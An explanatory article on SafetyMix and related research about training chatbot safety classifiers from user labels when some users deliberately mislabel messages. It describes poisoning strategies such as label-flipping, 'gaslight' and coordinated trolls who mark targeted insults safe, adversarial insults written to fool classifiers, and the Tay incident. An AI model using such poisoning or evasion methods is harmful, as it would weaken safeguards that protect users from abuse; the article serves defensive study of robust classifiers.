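# Learning from users' safe/unsafe labels when some users mislabel on purpose

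## Why systems learn safety from users, and why some labels are false

A safety classifier is a program that predicts whether a message is safe or unsafe, where "unsafe" covers insults, threats, hate and similar language. Chatbot developers use classifiers to screen both what people type and what the chatbot is about to answer. A classifier learns from examples labeled by paid annotators or by the chatbot's own users as they chat. Labels from users are cheap and plentiful, but some users lie. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces SafetyMix, a benchmark built at Meta AI to measure how much false labels harm a classifier and how much of that harm software can undo. In the paper, "helpers" are users who label in good faith, and "trolls" are users whose labels are false, through malice or carelessness.

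A user supplies a message x and a label y, which is 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. For example, "It must be peaceful in your head, with so little going on" contains no swear words, but a careful reader would label it 1 because it is an insult. A classifier trains on many such pairs, adjusting its weights until its outputs are close to the labels. It then outputs a probability that a new message is unsafe, and the developer picks a threshold, often one half, above which the message counts as unsafe.

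This procedure does not check whether the labels are correct. If enough users label veiled insults 0, the classifier learns that veiled insults are safe. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) uses y for the correct label and y* for the label the user gave, so a label is false whenever y* ≠ y.

### What users offer that paid annotators do not

The most obvious reason to ask users for labels is to save money. Ju and colleagues point out that annotators deserve pay well above the minimum wage and that the pool of available workers is limited. The best cost figures come from a related task. For *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) released a free fantasy role-playing game in which people chatted with a dialogue model, and retrained the model on what the players wrote. The game drew 13,188 players, against 1,052 crowdworkers (people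 paid by the task online) for an earlier dataset in the same fantasy setting. Each line of the players' dialogue cost a fifth as much as a line from the crowdworkers, and that money went on advertising the game. The crowdworkers' data cost more than eight times as much as the players' to bring the model to the same accuracy at picking the real next line out of twenty candidates.

The players also wrote differently from the paid crowdworkers. They used "ur" 93 times as often, "smiles" about 13 times as often and "stab" more than 8 times as often, and they wrote much less about farms and harvests. A model trained only on crowdworkers' conversations therefore learns from conversations that its real users seldom have.

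However, these players supplied dialogue rather than safety labels. Sloppy dialogue still has some use, since accuracy fell slightly, from 87.06% to 86.69%, when Shuster and colleagues threw out the lowest-scoring games. A false safety label, by contrast, teaches the classifier the wrong answer. The saving probably carries over to safety labels only in part, because finding the false ones costs money.

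Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) give evidence in *ToxicChat* that real use matters for safety in particular. They collected 10,166 messages that people had typed into Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, and found 7.1% of them toxic. A classifier trained on part of this collection did far better on the rest than the same model trained on six older toxicity datasets combined. Researchers still use the collection, for example to train and test a safety classifier in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026).

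Users wrote the messages in ToxicChat, but four researchers labelled them. Using trusted labellers works well for a fixed dataset but is hard to do at high volume. Lin and colleagues describe the work as highly costly because it needs trustworthy people, and they did it themselves. They didn't hand-label the messages that an existing toxicity detector scored as least toxic, which cut the work by about 60% and, in a trial, missed one toxic message in 48. Their sample also covers just two weeks of March and April 2023. Slang and tricks change after that, but users can keep labelling for as long as the chatbot runs.

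Users may also notice things that a model would miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took real conversations in which a user had complained about an answer and asked language models to revise the answer, with and without showing them the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't; the smaller one did so in 53% and 26%. However, another model graded the revisions, and on the real conversations its verdicts matched a human check only weakly (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got mixed results from training on similar complaints. The 2026 finding also concerns the quality of answers, so it is only indirect evidence that users can judge safety.

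### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual example of users teaching a system badly. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, expecting it to improve as people talked to it, and took it offline within 24 hours because it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability that the company overlooked. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) blamed Tay's design because it gave Tay no way to judge the credibility of the people teaching it.

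How much Tay learned is less clear. Fortune (2016) attributed part of the trouble to a design that had Tay repeat users' statements. James Vincent of The Verge, in a passage that Mind Matters (2018) reprinted, traced many of the nastiest posts to users who typed "repeat after me", though some of the stranger ones came unprompted. Repeating a statement is not the same as learning from it, and nobody gave Tay safe/unsafe labels. Tay is better evidence about users' motives, because some people organised to spoil a public system that was supposed to change with what people told it.

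### Four ways to get a wrong-looking label

Most wrong labels are probably not part of a plot. For example, four users might each have marked the remark about the peaceful head 0.

The first user made an honest mistake. She read only the opening words and took the remark for a compliment on a calm mind. Ilagan allows for such mistakes by having good-faith users in his simulation get 5% of their labels wrong, a rate he assumed rather than measured.

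The second user clicks the nearest button without reading the message. Since there are only two buttons, a label chosen at random is right half the time.

The third read it with care and thinks it is ordinary banter, and it is not obvious that she is wrong. *Why So Toxic?* (2022), a study of how chatbots come to give toxic replies, says that thresholds for toxicity detectors are hard to set partly because the definition of toxicity is "very subjective". Experts disagree too. Clinicians who rated a chatbot's replies to people in mental distress agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). A developer can't settle the matter by looking up a standard definition either, because existing safety datasets divide up the unsafe categories inconsistently, as Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Triaging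 Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. Some feedback is also a matter of taste. In the conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied, a model judged that only 47.9% of the complaints should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

Chance could account for much of the agreement among ToxicChat's annotators. They agreed on 96.11% of a trial batch, but only 7.22% of that batch was toxic. Two people who each marked 7.22% of messages as toxic at random would agree on about 87% of them, because both would call nearly everything safe.

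The fourth user knows perfectly well that the remark is an insult, and marks it safe so that the classifier will let insults through.

All four have sent the developer the same thing, one message and one 0, and the 0 doesn't show why the user chose it. The developer has to look for evidence of the reason in the message's wording, the user's other labels, or what other users said about the same message. Even that evidence may not settle the question, because someone with a long run of odd labels may be lying or may have an unusual but consistent view of what is offensive.

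The reason for a false label matters because the effects differ. Random slips go in both directions and partly cancel out over many labels, whereas people who lie with a shared aim all push the same way. A developer who deletes every label that departs from the majority view will delete the sincere minority's labels along with the liars'. SafetyMix avoids this last problem by treating one set of crowdworkers' labels as the truth and having its simulated users depart from it by fixed rules. This makes measurement possible but leaves out users who sincerely disagree.

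### Training, checking and scoring a classifier

Developers divide their labelled messages into three sets. The classifier learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to make choices such as when to stop training. They use the test set only at the end, to calculate the final score, so its labels need to be correct. Ju and colleagues use 200 messages for training, 24 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Of the test messages, 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe.

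Early stopping is the main use of the validation set here. A classifier goes over its training messages many times. It learns general patterns in the first passes and the quirks of those particular 200 messages, including false labels, in later ones. Suppose that after each of five passes the classifier gets 9, 6, 4, 5 and 7 of the 24 validation messages wrong. Early stopping means keeping the version from the third pass. In SafetyMix the validation labels also come from users, so these counts can be misleading. A classifier that rightly calls the veiled insult unsafe is counted as wrong if a troll labelled it safe. For simplicity, Ilagan gave the validation set correct labels, which a real deployer may not have.

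Developers can look for false labels in the training set by using k-fold cross-validation, which compares each label with a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. This matters because a model trained on all 200 messages may have memorised the false labels. With k = 4, the developer splits the 200 messages into four folds of 50, trains a model on three of them, and uses it to predict the labels of the remaining 50. Repeating this with each fold left out in turn takes four models and gives every message a held-out prediction, meaning one from a model that wasn't trained on that message's label.

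Suppose the held-out prediction for the remark about the peaceful head is 0.85, an 85% chance of being unsafe, but the user labeled it 0, or safe. The label is suspicious but not proven false, since the model learned from other users' labels and some of those are false too. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to train k extra models, and Ilagan counts this among its main drawbacks.

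Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are right, and recall is the share of unsafe messages that it catches. Suppose a classifier flags 80 of the 1,000 test messages as unsafe and is right about 60 of them. Its precision is 60 out of 80, or 75%. If the test set has 100 unsafe messages, its recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%. A detector can score well on one measure and still be nearly useless. On ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues measured 84.3% precision and 11.7% recall for OpenAI's moderation tool, so most of its flags were right but it missed most of the unsafe messages. HateBERT, a model for detecting abusive language, had 6.3% precision and 77.3% recall. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two. The model trained on ToxicChat had an F1 score of 72.1, compared with 42.7 for the six older datasets combined.

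Precision and recall also apply to a search for false labels. If 40 of 200 training labels are false and a filter removes 50 labels, 30 of them false, its precision is 60% (30 of 50) and its recall is 75% (30 of 40). The filter has left 10 false labels in the training set and removed 20 correct ones.

Ordinary accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, works poorly when unsafe messages are rare. On the SafetyMix test set a program that answers "safe" to everything is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by taking the share of safe messages that the classifier gets right and the share of unsafe messages that it gets right, and averaging the two. Here is how that lazy program compares with the classifier that flagged 80 messages:

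| | Always answers "safe" | Flags 80, 60 of them rightly |
|---|---|---|
| Safe messages right | 900 of 900 (100%) | 880 of 900 (97.8%) |
| Unsafe messages right | 0 of 100 (0%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Accuracy | 90% | 94% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 78.9% |

The two differ by only four points in accuracy, although one of them never catches anything unsafe. Ju and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy. Ilagan reports plain accuracy on the same test set, but he marks on his charts the score for always answering "safe" so that readers can see which results beat it.

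Balanced accuracy doesn't measure how often a flag is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or one in 10,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and compared detecting them to testing for a rare disease. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 99% of the messages in each class, so its balanced accuracy is 99%. Out of a million messages, 100 belong to the rare class, and the classifier catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. This problem would hardly show in a test set where one message in ten is unsafe.

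## How SafetyMix simulates honest and misleading users

To measure how many false labels a method catches, you have to know which labels are false, and real users don't say when they are lying. Ju and colleagues therefore gave labelled messages to simulated users, who either keep each label or change it by a fixed rule. Each "user" in SafetyMix is a small batch of messages plus a rule for labelling them, with no live chat involved.

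### Where the messages come from

The messages come from an earlier project, *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, in which Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages, meaning ones unfit for "a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". They chose this wording so that the workers could judge for themselves what was unacceptable.

Dinan and colleagues collected messages in two ways. For the standard collection, crowdworkers wrote 3,000 messages that they considered offensive. For the adversarial collection, crowdworkers had to write offensive messages that a classifier would label safe. Each worker could win up to five points, with two tries at each point, and saw the classifier's label after every try. After every 1,000 messages, they retrained the classifier and began a new round, in which a message had to fool both the original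 classifier and the latest one. The average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

The contest changed how people wrote. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the standard messages, but in only 2.6% of the adversarial messages from the first round and 1.2% of those from the third. Use of the word "not" rose from 2.8% of standard messages to 9.8% of third-round ones, probably because negation confuses classifiers. Annotators also read 100 messages of each kind without knowing which was which. They found more figurative language in the adversarial messages than in the standard ones (19% versus 11%), but less bullying (28% versus 60%). One adversarial message used the phrase "snakes hiding in the grass", in which no single word is offensive.

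Adversarial text is hard to classify even when every label is correct. Dinan and colleagues trained a classifier on the standard collection and an older set of Wikipedia comments. Its F1 score was 88.0 on standard messages but only 41.8 on adversarial ones. Training on the adversarial collection instead raised the score on adversarial messages to 67.6.

Since the workers had written only offensive messages, Dinan and colleagues added nine safe messages for each offensive one. For both collections, these came from ConvAI2, a dataset of conversations in which pairs of strangers get to know each other by talking about their interests. "Adversarial" therefore describes only the unsafe part of the adversarial collection. Neither collection was designed to include harmless messages that sound vicious, such as "I could murder a sandwich". A classifier could also do fairly well by learning to recognise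 small talk and treating everything else as unsafe, and its benchmark score might not show this.

Ju and colleagues describe their pool as 30,000 of these messages, half standard and half adversarial, with 10% unsafe. Dinan and colleagues list 30,000 messages in each collection, or 60,000 in all, so SafetyMix probably draws on only part of the data. The difference hardly matters for an experiment that uses a few hundred messages at a time.

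### Building one run

Ju and colleagues draw each simulated user's number of messages from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so about 95% of users have between 6 and 14. Helpers supply half of the 200 training messages and half of the 24 validation messages, and trolls supply the rest. The training set therefore has messages from around ten helpers and ten trolls, and the validation set from only two or three users.

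All the trolls in a run are the same type. Making half the population trolls is best seen as a stress test rather than an estimate of how many real users lie. Ilagan, who reused the same data, also tried a population of 90% trolls.

The test set has correct labels throughout. It contains only standard text, so it does not measure how well a classifier handles veiled insults.

### The seven types of user

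Ju and colleagues define each type by how difficult its messages are, whether they include both safe and unsafe text, and how the user labels them:

| User | Messages submitted | Labelling rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | Standard, safe and unsafe | Always correct | "i hate you": unsafe |
| Troll | Standard, safe and unsafe | Flips 80% of labels | "i hate you": safe |
| Master troll | Adversarial, safe and unsafe | Flips 80% of labels | "You're all snakes hiding in the grass": safe |
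| Lazy troll | Standard, safe and unsafe | Picks 80% of labels at random | "hi how are you?": unsafe |
| Safe troll | Standard and adversarial, safe and unsafe | Always "safe" | "i hate you": safe |
| Unsafe troll | Standard and adversarial, safe and unsafe | Always "unsafe" | "hi how are you?": unsafe |
| Gaslight troll | Adversarial, unsafe only | Always "safe" | "It must be peaceful in your head, with so little going on": safe |

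The two short messages come from Dinan and colleagues' demonstration of their released classifier, which labels both correctly with more than 99.9% confidence. The two longer ones are illustrations. A developer who sees only "i hate you" labeled "safe" can't tell whether a troll, a lazy troll or a safe troll sent it.

A troll who flips a label always makes it wrong, but a label picked at random is wrong only half the time. A lazy troll, who picks 80% of labels at random, therefore gets only 40% of all labels wrong. The 80% rate applies only to trolls, master trolls and lazy trolls, and Ju and colleagues made it adjustable in their released code.

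The master troll differs from the ordinary troll only in its unsafe messages, which are subtle rather than blunt. Both flip labels at the same rate, and their safe messages are the same kind of small talk.

A transition matrix describes these habits more exactly. It gives the probability that a user reports each label y* when the correct label is y. For the troll and the master troll it is:

| | Reports "safe" (y* = 0) | Reports "unsafe" (y* = 1) |
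|---|---|---|
| Message is safe (y = 0) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Message is unsafe (y = 1) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Each row adds up to 1 because the user has to report one label or the other, so two numbers describe any user: a, the probability of calling a safe message unsafe, and b, the probability of calling an unsafe message safe. Both are 0 for helpers, 0.8 for trolls and master trolls, and 0.4 for lazy trolls. A safe troll has a = 0 and b = 1, and an unsafe troll has a = 1 and b = 0. A gaslight troll has b = 1 and no value for a, because it never submits safe messages.

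The matrix doesn't include the difficulty of the text, so the troll and the master troll have the same matrix. It also doesn't include how many of a user's messages are unsafe, which is needed to calculate how many labels are false.

### How many of the 200 labels are false

Ju and colleagues state that most user types submit both safe and unsafe messages, but they don't make clear in what proportion. Users may simply draw from the pool, in which case about 10% of their messages are unsafe, or Ju and colleagues may have balanced the two classes, in which case about half are.

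Results from Ju and colleagues suggest that about half the messages were unsafe. In one experiment, they used a method that discards all the messages of any user it judges to be a troll. Its precision, the share of discarded labels that were false, was 48% with safe trolls and 52% with unsafe trolls. Recall was 95% both times, so the method was discarding nearly everything the trolls had sent. A safe troll's label is false exactly when the message is unsafe, so about 48% of the safe trolls' messages must have been unsafe. By the same reasoning, about 52% of the unsafe trolls' messages were safe. If only a tenth of the messages had been unsafe, precision would have been near 10% with safe trolls and 90% with unsafe trolls.

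This argument assumes that the method discarded few helpers. That seems right, because discarding many would have lowered both figures, and they would no longer add up to 100%. The training commands that Ju and colleagues published are also compatible with equal shares, but they are weaker evidence. They load the positive and negative examples as separate datasets, which makes balancing them easy but would work with any other proportion too.

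The expected number of false labels then follows from the transition matrix. If u is the share of a troll's messages that are unsafe, the share of false labels in the whole training set is

½ × [(1 − u) × a + u × b].

The half is there because helpers, who make no mistakes, supply the other 100 messages. For safe trolls with u = 0.5 the formula gives ½ × [0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1], or 25%. The full set of results is below, with the better-supported assumption first:

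| Trolls in the run | False labels if half the messages are unsafe | False labels if 10% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Troll or master troll | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Lazy troll | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Safe troll | 50 of 200 (25%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Unsafe troll | 50 of 200 (25%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Gaslight troll | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The choice of assumption changes the numbers a lot for safe and unsafe trolls, but not for other users. If 10% of messages were unsafe, the safe troll would be almost harmless. About 35% of safe trolls with ten messages would have no unsafe messages (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so all their labels would be correct.

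Troll types also differ in the direction of their errors, which the totals don't show. With half the messages unsafe, a run with ordinary trolls has about 40 unsafe messages marked safe and 40 safe messages marked unsafe, so the false labels pull the classifier in both directions. A run with safe trolls has 50 false labels, all of them unsafe messages marked safe, while a run with unsafe trolls has 50 safe messages marked unsafe. These two types can therefore push a classifier toward opposite errors.

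Safe trolls and gaslight trolls are hard to tell apart by counting labels, because both mark all 100 of their messages safe. The helpers mark 50 messages safe and 50 unsafe, so the developer sees 150 "safe" labels and 50 "unsafe" ones either way. A third of those "safe" labels are false with safe trolls, and two thirds with gaslight trolls. The two kinds of troll also submit different messages. Safe trolls and helpers both submit blunt insults, so the training set contains similar insults with opposite labels. Gaslight trolls submit adversarial text, which helpers never do, so nobody labels a subtle insult correctly in a gaslight run.

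The same counting is more worrying for the validation set. Suppose that 12 of its 24 messages come from gaslight trolls and the other 12 come from helpers, six safe and six unsafe. A perfect classifier would agree with all 12 helper labels and none of the trolls' labels, so its accuracy would be 50%. A program that always answers "safe" would agree with 18 of the 24 labels, so its accuracy would be 75%. A developer who chose between the two by plain accuracy would keep the second, even though it never flags an unsafe message.

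### Strengths and limits of the design

The simulation's main advantage is that Ju and colleagues know which labels they changed, so they can count the false labels a method caught and the correct ones it threw away. With real users, someone would have to relabel the data first. The researchers can also change one thing at a time. For example, the troll and the master troll produce the same expected number of false labels, so a difference between their results should mostly reflect the subtler wording of the master troll's unsafe messages.

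Some of the "correct" labels may be wrong, though. Dinan and colleagues had two crowdworkers review every safe message, but they labeled a message unsafe because its writer considered it offensive. In the adversarial contest, a worker could also earn points by submitting something fairly harmless and calling it offensive, since the classifier would rightly pass it as safe. A gaslight troll who marked that message "safe" would be labeling it correctly. This probably didn't happen often. Dinan and colleagues report that the messages from both collections were clearly offensive, and the points didn't affect the workers' pay.

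The samples are very small. Dinan and colleagues trained on 24,000 messages from each collection, 120 times as many as in a SafetyMix run. With only about ten trolls in training, each accounts for roughly a tenth of the false labels, so one unusual batch of messages can affect the results. Ten messages are also few to judge a user by. If each of a lazy troll's ten labels has a 40% chance of being false, about one lazy troll in twenty will have no more than one false label and look much like a careful user who made one mistake.

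The test set is larger but still has only 100 unsafe messages. For the classifier in the earlier example, which caught 60 of them, the balanced accuracy of 78.9% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Comparisons between two classifiers are somewhat more reliable than this margin suggests, because both are tested on the same 1,000 messages. Still, a difference of a point or two in a single run would be only weak evidence that one classifier is better.

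Using one type of troll per run makes the results easier to interpret, but a real chatbot would have several types at once, which could hide some signs of mislabeling. With ten safe trolls, 150 of the 200 labels are "safe", and a developer might notice the imbalance. Five safe trolls and five unsafe trolls would produce 100 labels of each kind, the same as if everyone were honest, although 50 of the 200 labels would still be false.

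SafetyMix trolls also never change their behaviour. A real troll could label nine messages correctly to earn trust and then lie about the tenth, or stop flipping labels after noticing the system ignored them. The crowdworkers who wrote the adversarial messages did adapt, dropping profanity as the classifier learned to catch it. But they were trying to win a game, and real trolls may be less persistent.

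The simulated trolls also don't work together. Ten safe trolls all bias the classifier in the same direction, but each gets a random mixture of messages. Organised trolls could agree to mark insults against one group of people as safe and label everything else honestly. They would mislabel far fewer messages, so their records would look better than those of any troll in SafetyMix. The coordinated attack that Microsoft blamed for Tay's failure suggests that developers should take this possibility seriously.

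All the messages are in English, and they appear to be single messages, since Dinan and colleagues made the standard collection only in that form. This leaves out a good deal of language that is unsafe only in context, such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" in reply to "Should I hurt myself?" For a separate collection of 3,000 offensive replies, Dinan and colleagues' best classifier had an F1 score of 66.4 with the preceding conversation and 59.0 without it. Any system that processes one message at a time would have difficulty catching a troll who labels such a reply "safe".

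Finally, a SafetyMix classifier learns from its users only once. A deployed system would go through repeated cycles in which users label messages, the developer retrains the classifier, and users respond to the new version. Dinan and colleagues found that attacks can change considerably from one cycle to the next. A classifier trained on the first 1,000 standard offensive messages had an F1 score of 51.7 on the adversarial messages from round one, but only 10.8 on those from round two, when workers had faced a stronger classifier. False labels could make this worse. If trolls' labels train the classifier to treat one kind of insult as safe, more of those insults will get through, and the trolls can label them "safe" too before the next retraining.

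## What false labels do to an ordinary classifier

When all the users were helpers, the SafetyMix classifier had an error of 4% after learning from 200 messages. It did well partly because Ju and colleagues started from a large network already trained on Reddit conversations, so it only had to learn from the 200 messages how to separate safe from unsafe. They then made half the users trolls and trained the classifier in the same way, treating every label as correct, which they call standard training.

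Error here means 100% minus balanced accuracy, so guessing gives 50%. The table sets the results beside the expected number of false labels, assuming as before that half of all messages are unsafe:

| Trolls in the run | False labels out of 200 | Error with standard training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4% |
| Lazy troll | 40 | 16% |
| Safe troll | 50 | 21% |
| Unsafe troll | 50 | 22% |
| Master troll | 80 | 29% |
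| Troll | 80 | 31% |

An error rate of 31% would make the classifier a poor filter. If it made mistakes equally often on both classes, it would miss 31 of the 100 unsafe test messages and flag 279 of the 900 safe ones. Only about one flag in five would be correct, compared with nearly three in four at a 4% error rate.

Deleting every message from the trolls undoes most of the damage, but it requires knowing which users are trolls. Ju and colleagues compared other methods against this "oracle removal", which reduced the error to between 5% and 8%. The remaining gap probably comes from having half as much data. Oracle removal leaves about 100 helper messages no matter which trolls it removes, so the spread from 5% to 8% should be mostly chance, and differences of one or two percentage points elsewhere in the results deserve little weight.

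A method could outperform oracle removal, which discards the trolls' correct labels along with their false ones. About half of a safe troll's labels are correct. A method that corrected the false labels could learn from all 200 messages.

### Does the number of false labels explain the damage?

Ju and colleagues attribute the differences between troll types to how many examples each type mislabels. The errors in the table fit this explanation well, since each is within two percentage points of 4% plus one point for every three false labels. Safe and unsafe trolls do nearly equal damage, which is further evidence that half the messages were unsafe, because otherwise the two types would have produced very different numbers of false labels.

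The master troll flips as many labels as the ordinary troll, but its insults are subtle. The test set has only blunt insults, and in a master-troll run only helpers submit those, so all the blunt insults in training have correct labels. Even so, the error was 29%, only slightly below the 31% with the ordinary troll. This suggests that the classifier treated subtle and blunt insults much the same, or that 200 messages were too few for it to learn the difference.

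The rule of thumb can't hold as the share of false labels approaches half, though. Ju and colleagues also varied the share of flipped labels, and when half were flipped, the error reached 50%, which is no better than guessing. The rule would predict only 37% for 100 false labels out of 200. So the last few false labels do much more harm than the first few, and the theory of label noise explains why.

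### When lies don't depend on the text

The simplest theory assumes that users mislabel safe messages at a fixed rate a and unsafe messages at a fixed rate b, whatever the message says. Here a and b are averages over all users, including helpers. With ordinary trolls, both are 0.4, half the trolls' own rate. With safe trolls, a is 0 and b is 0.5.

A message x can get the label "unsafe" in two ways. Either it is unsafe and the user labels it correctly, or it is safe and the user mislabels it. Adding the two gives

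P(labelled unsafe | x) = (1 − b) × P(unsafe | x) + a × (1 − P(unsafe | x)) = a + (1 − a − b) × P(unsafe | x).

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, built their methods on this formula. P(unsafe | x) is the share of careful readers' labels that would be "unsafe" for messages like x, and a classifier trained on false labels learns the left-hand side instead. Here is what the formula gives for three messages:

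| True probability of "unsafe" | With ordinary trolls (a = b = 0.4) | With safe trolls (a = 0, b = 0.5) | With more trolls (a = b = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 41% | 2.5% | 59% |
| 60% | 52% | 30% | 48% |
| 90% | 58% | 45% | 42% |

With ordinary trolls, the rates at which the three messages get the label "unsafe" stay in the right order and on the right side of one half, but the differences between them are multiplied by 1 − a − b, here 0.2. This factor is positive as long as a + b is below 1, so a more offensive message still gets the label "unsafe" more often. At a + b = 1 the factor is zero, every message gets the label equally often, and the SafetyMix error reaches 50%.

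When a + b is above 1, the order reverses, as in the last column. Trolls who flip 80% of labels push the sum past 1 once they make up more than 62.5% of users. The developer can't detect this from the labels alone, because a = b = 0.6 produces the same labels as a = b = 0.4 would if every safe message were unsafe and vice versa. The developer therefore needs some outside reason to trust the majority.

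The safe-troll column ranks the messages correctly, but one half is the wrong threshold for it. Even the message that is 90% likely to be unsafe is labeled unsafe only 45% of the time, so a classifier with that threshold would classify it as safe. The correct threshold is (1 + a − b) / 2, which is 0.25 for safe trolls and 0.75 for unsafe trolls. It stays at one half when a and b are equal.

A classifier that let nearly everything through would have an error close to 50%, but the error with safe trolls was 21%. It was probably lower because Ju and colleagues filled training batches with equal numbers of messages that users had called safe and unsafe. A safe-troll run has 150 "safe" labels and 50 "unsafe" ones, so this balancing makes each "unsafe" label count three times as much as a "safe" one. A clear insult gets each label half the time, so after the reweighting its "unsafe" labels outweigh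 its "safe" ones by three to one.

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) calls balanced error "corruption-immune", meaning that a developer can minimise it without knowing the flip rates a and b. The developer can also maximise AUC, the probability that a random unsafe message scores higher than a random safe one, without knowing these rates. Other measures, such as the F1 score, require them.

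### Why 200 labels aren't enough

Ordinary trolls leave both the order and the threshold intact when data is unlimited, but the error rose to 31% because the data was limited. With a = b = 0.4, users label a clear insult "unsafe" only 60% of the time, so most labels in a small sample can easily be wrong. With 11 similar insults, this happens about 25% of the time. With lazy trolls, who leave 80% of labels correct, the chance is about 1%. With ordinary trolls and 101 similar insults, it is about 2%.

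The number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to 1 / (1 − a − b)². With ordinary trolls, that is 25 times as many labels as with honest users. The number rises without limit as a + b approaches 1, which is why the damage speeds up as the share of false labels nears half. SafetyMix therefore probably exaggerates the harm that ordinary trolls would do to a service with many thousands of labels, provided their lies don't depend on the text.

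In experiments by Natarajan and colleagues, the effect of false labels varied a lot from one problem to another. On an artificial problem with two input numbers, an ordinary classifier was 90.8% accurate with correct labels and still 88.5% accurate when 40% of labels in each class were flipped. On a medical dataset with 270 records, even a method designed for false labels fell from 83% to 57% accuracy as the flip rate rose from 20% to 40%.

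### Correcting the loss

That method changes the loss, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce. Write L(unsafe) for the classifier's penalty on a message if the label is "unsafe", and L(safe) for its penalty if the label is "safe". Natarajan and colleagues replace these with

- for a message that the user called unsafe: [(1 − a) × L(unsafe) − b × L(safe)] / (1 − a − b)
- for a message that the user called safe: [(1 − b) × L(safe) − a × L(unsafe)] / (1 − a − b)

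The subtraction makes up for labels that are probably false. The corrected penalty is "unbiased", meaning that on average it equals the penalty the true label would have given.

Suppose the classifier rates the remark about the peaceful head as probably unsafe, with L(unsafe) = 0.2 and L(safe) = 1.6, and a = b = 0.4. The corrected penalty is (0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 1.6) / 0.2 = −2.6 if the user called the remark unsafe, and (0.6 × 1.6 − 0.4 × 0.2) / 0.2 = 4.4 if the user called it safe. The remark is unsafe, so users call it unsafe 60% of the time, and the corrected penalty averages 0.6 × (−2.6) + 0.4 × 4.4 = 0.2, which equals L(unsafe). If the remark were safe, the average would be 0.4 × (−2.6) + 0.6 × 4.4 = 1.6, which equals L(safe).

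In the example, the method estimates a penalty of 0.2 by averaging numbers as far apart as −2.6 and 4.4, so it needs many labels before the average is stable. The correction removes the bias but can't restore the lost contrast. Equal flip rates create little bias, so the correction should help most when users lie mainly in one direction.

The formula also needs the rates a and b. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this the bottleneck in practice, because estimating them takes extra assumptions, clean labels or several labels for the same item. Natarajan and colleagues chose the rates that gave the best cross-validation accuracy on the noisy data, and found that moderately wrong rates usually did little harm. Researchers also use similar corrections when training language models on people's preferences.

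### When lies depend on the text

Real trolls may well lie about some messages and not others. Suppose a group of them labels 80% of insults against one nationality "safe" and labels everything else honestly. An insult against that nationality with a 95% chance of being unsafe will get the label "unsafe" only 19% of the time. A rude joke with a 30% chance of being unsafe will get that label 30% of the time, because nobody lies about it. The classifier now ranks the joke as worse than the insult, although a + b is below 1 for both. Changing the threshold can't fix this, and neither can a correction that uses average rates. If one insult in ten targets that nationality, the average b is only 0.08, which looks harmless.

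Master trolls create the same problem in SafetyMix, even though each flips labels at a fixed rate. Only trolls submit subtle insults, so 80% of the labels on those are false, while all the labels on blunt insults are correct. Gaslight trolls, whose results come later, take this further.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) shows that the most accurate classifier is the same as with honest labels if, for any given text, users flip "safe" and "unsafe" equally often and less than half the time. The flip rate can vary from message to message. Under these conditions, whichever label is more likely to be correct for a message is also the one users give it more often. For example, a message that is 90% likely to be unsafe still gets that label 54% of the time when the flip rate is 45%.

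This result covers plain accuracy but not balanced accuracy. When unsafe messages are rare, a classifier with good balanced accuracy has to flag messages that are well under 50% likely to be unsafe. Suppose it should flag any message with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe. Where nobody lies, the cutoff on the learned probability is also 10%, but where users flip 40% of labels, it is 42%. The developer would need to know the flip rate for each message to set the cutoff.

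The 2016 paper also proves that the ranking stays the same if flips are most common on borderline messages and become rarer as messages get clearer, provided the two flip rates meet a further technical condition. Honest mistakes tend to follow this pattern. In one experiment, Menon and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels on handwritten sixes and sevens, mostly on the digits that were hard to tell apart, and an ordinary linear model still got 94.5% of the test digits right. Trolls who call blunt insults safe are instead mislabeling clear cases.

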